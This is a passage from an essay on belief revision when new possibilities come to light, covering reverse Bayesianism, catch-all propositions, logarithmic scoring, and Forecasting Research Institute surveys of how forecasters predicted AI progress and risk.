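The rules also leave an agent some freedom when he divides an old possibility into finer ones. In an earlier version of his paper, Dietrich imagines someone who thinks that a war between two countries is likely. Then she realises that a war would require one country to attack the other, and she finds an attack by either one implausible. The event is the same, but she now thinks it is unlikely. A possibility might therefore be negligible under one description and worth planning for under another, even if the agent makes no mistake in arithmetic.

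Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson objected to reverse Bayesianism in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). In one of their cases, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are probably having an affair rather than just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, a possibility that had not occurred to you. You should now think an affair less likely relative to their being just good friends, but reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratio of the two probabilities fixed.

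The following illustrative numbers show what has happened.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Just good friends, no party | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Just good friends, planning a party | not in the model | 0.5 |

The ratio of "affair" to "just good friends" has fallen from 4:1 to 2:3. A defender of the rule can point out that the ratio between the first two rows is still 4:1, so the rule holds for the possibilities you had in mind at the start. But this makes the rule less useful, because to apply it you have to know which of your old beliefs the new possibility bears on, and a new technology may bear on almost all of them. Someone who first hears of nuclear weapons should reconsider both how a future war might end and how likely it is to start.

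Steele and Stefánsson also proposed two principles about anticipating such changes, and London and Mohseni adopt both. An agent's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after her awareness grows, and she should not expect her preferences to change in a particular direction. If she foresees that learning about new dangers will make her more cautious, she should already be more cautious.

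To apply this to things she can't yet describe, she needs a proposition that stands for them. London and Mohseni mention a *catch-all*, which in their model represents all the acts the agent has not yet thought of. Discovering a new act then means dividing up the catch-all, so nothing has to be added to the model from outside. The planner could also use one for dangers. If he had kept 5% for "something I haven't thought of", he could have taken the tsunami's 2% from that and left his other probabilities alone.

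The planner must also decide how bad the catch-all is. In London and Mohseni's model, the present value of an act should equal the average value the agent expects it to have once she understands it better. They don't require strict reverse Bayesianism, because closer thought can show that an act is more or less probable than it seemed. Their condition stops her from being predictably too optimistic, but it doesn't determine the value she starts with. A planner who has never been surprised by the sea has little basis for estimating either the catch-all's probability or how bad it would be.

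### What forecasters expected of AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are a recent test of how people handle technologies that do not yet exist. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were *superforecasters*, people with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

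Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. The other three questions were about scores on MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects; and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test.

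The *logarithmic score* measures how badly a forecast did. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the penalty is log₂(1/p). The penalty is 1 when p is one half, and each further halving of p adds 1.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Penalty | Experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| MATH result | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
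| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |

These forecasts were low, but none was zero. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who had given the gold medal probability zero would have had an infinite penalty, which no later success could offset. Under squared error, the penalty is 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3% and 1 for a forecast of zero, so the difference is small. The logarithmic score is the better guide here because it reflects how much evidence a forecaster would need to change her mind. To reach even odds, someone at 2.3% needs evidence about 42 times as likely if the medal is coming as if it is not, and someone at 8.6% needs evidence about 11 times as likely, but no amount of evidence is enough for someone at zero.

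Giving unlikely events a small probability instead of zero also adds little to a forecaster's penalty when they don't happen. Suppose she gives 1% to each of a hundred unlikely events and one of them happens. The 99 events that did not happen contribute only 1.4 to her total penalty of about 8.

The same forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology, so people don't always underestimate new technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Assuming that nothing unusual will happen can therefore produce a good record for years, as it did for the laboratory that never funded its project.

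The olympiad forecasts also depended on what other people would choose to do. A forecaster in 2022 had to consider both whether any company would put enough effort into mathematics and whether that effort would succeed. A company that read the 2.3% as its own chance of success if it tried would have made the same mistake as the laboratory.

In 2026, forecasters no longer treat transformative AI as a rare event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year that asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans, for a total of 35%. The total for superforecasters was 31.5%. Both groups' expectations had risen since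 the summer of 2025.

The survey also covered artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their tasks and costs at most five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they would, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' answers were spread widely, with a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065.

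AI systems nearly reached the level predicted in one of the shorter-term forecasts before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey began, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey began, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

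Dangers from AI are no longer negligible in these forecasts either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, both experts and superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050. These long-range forecasts are much harder to check than the olympiad forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and the probability they gave to a global catastrophe by 2100. A good short-term record therefore gives little reason to prefer one person's low probability of catastrophe to another's high one.
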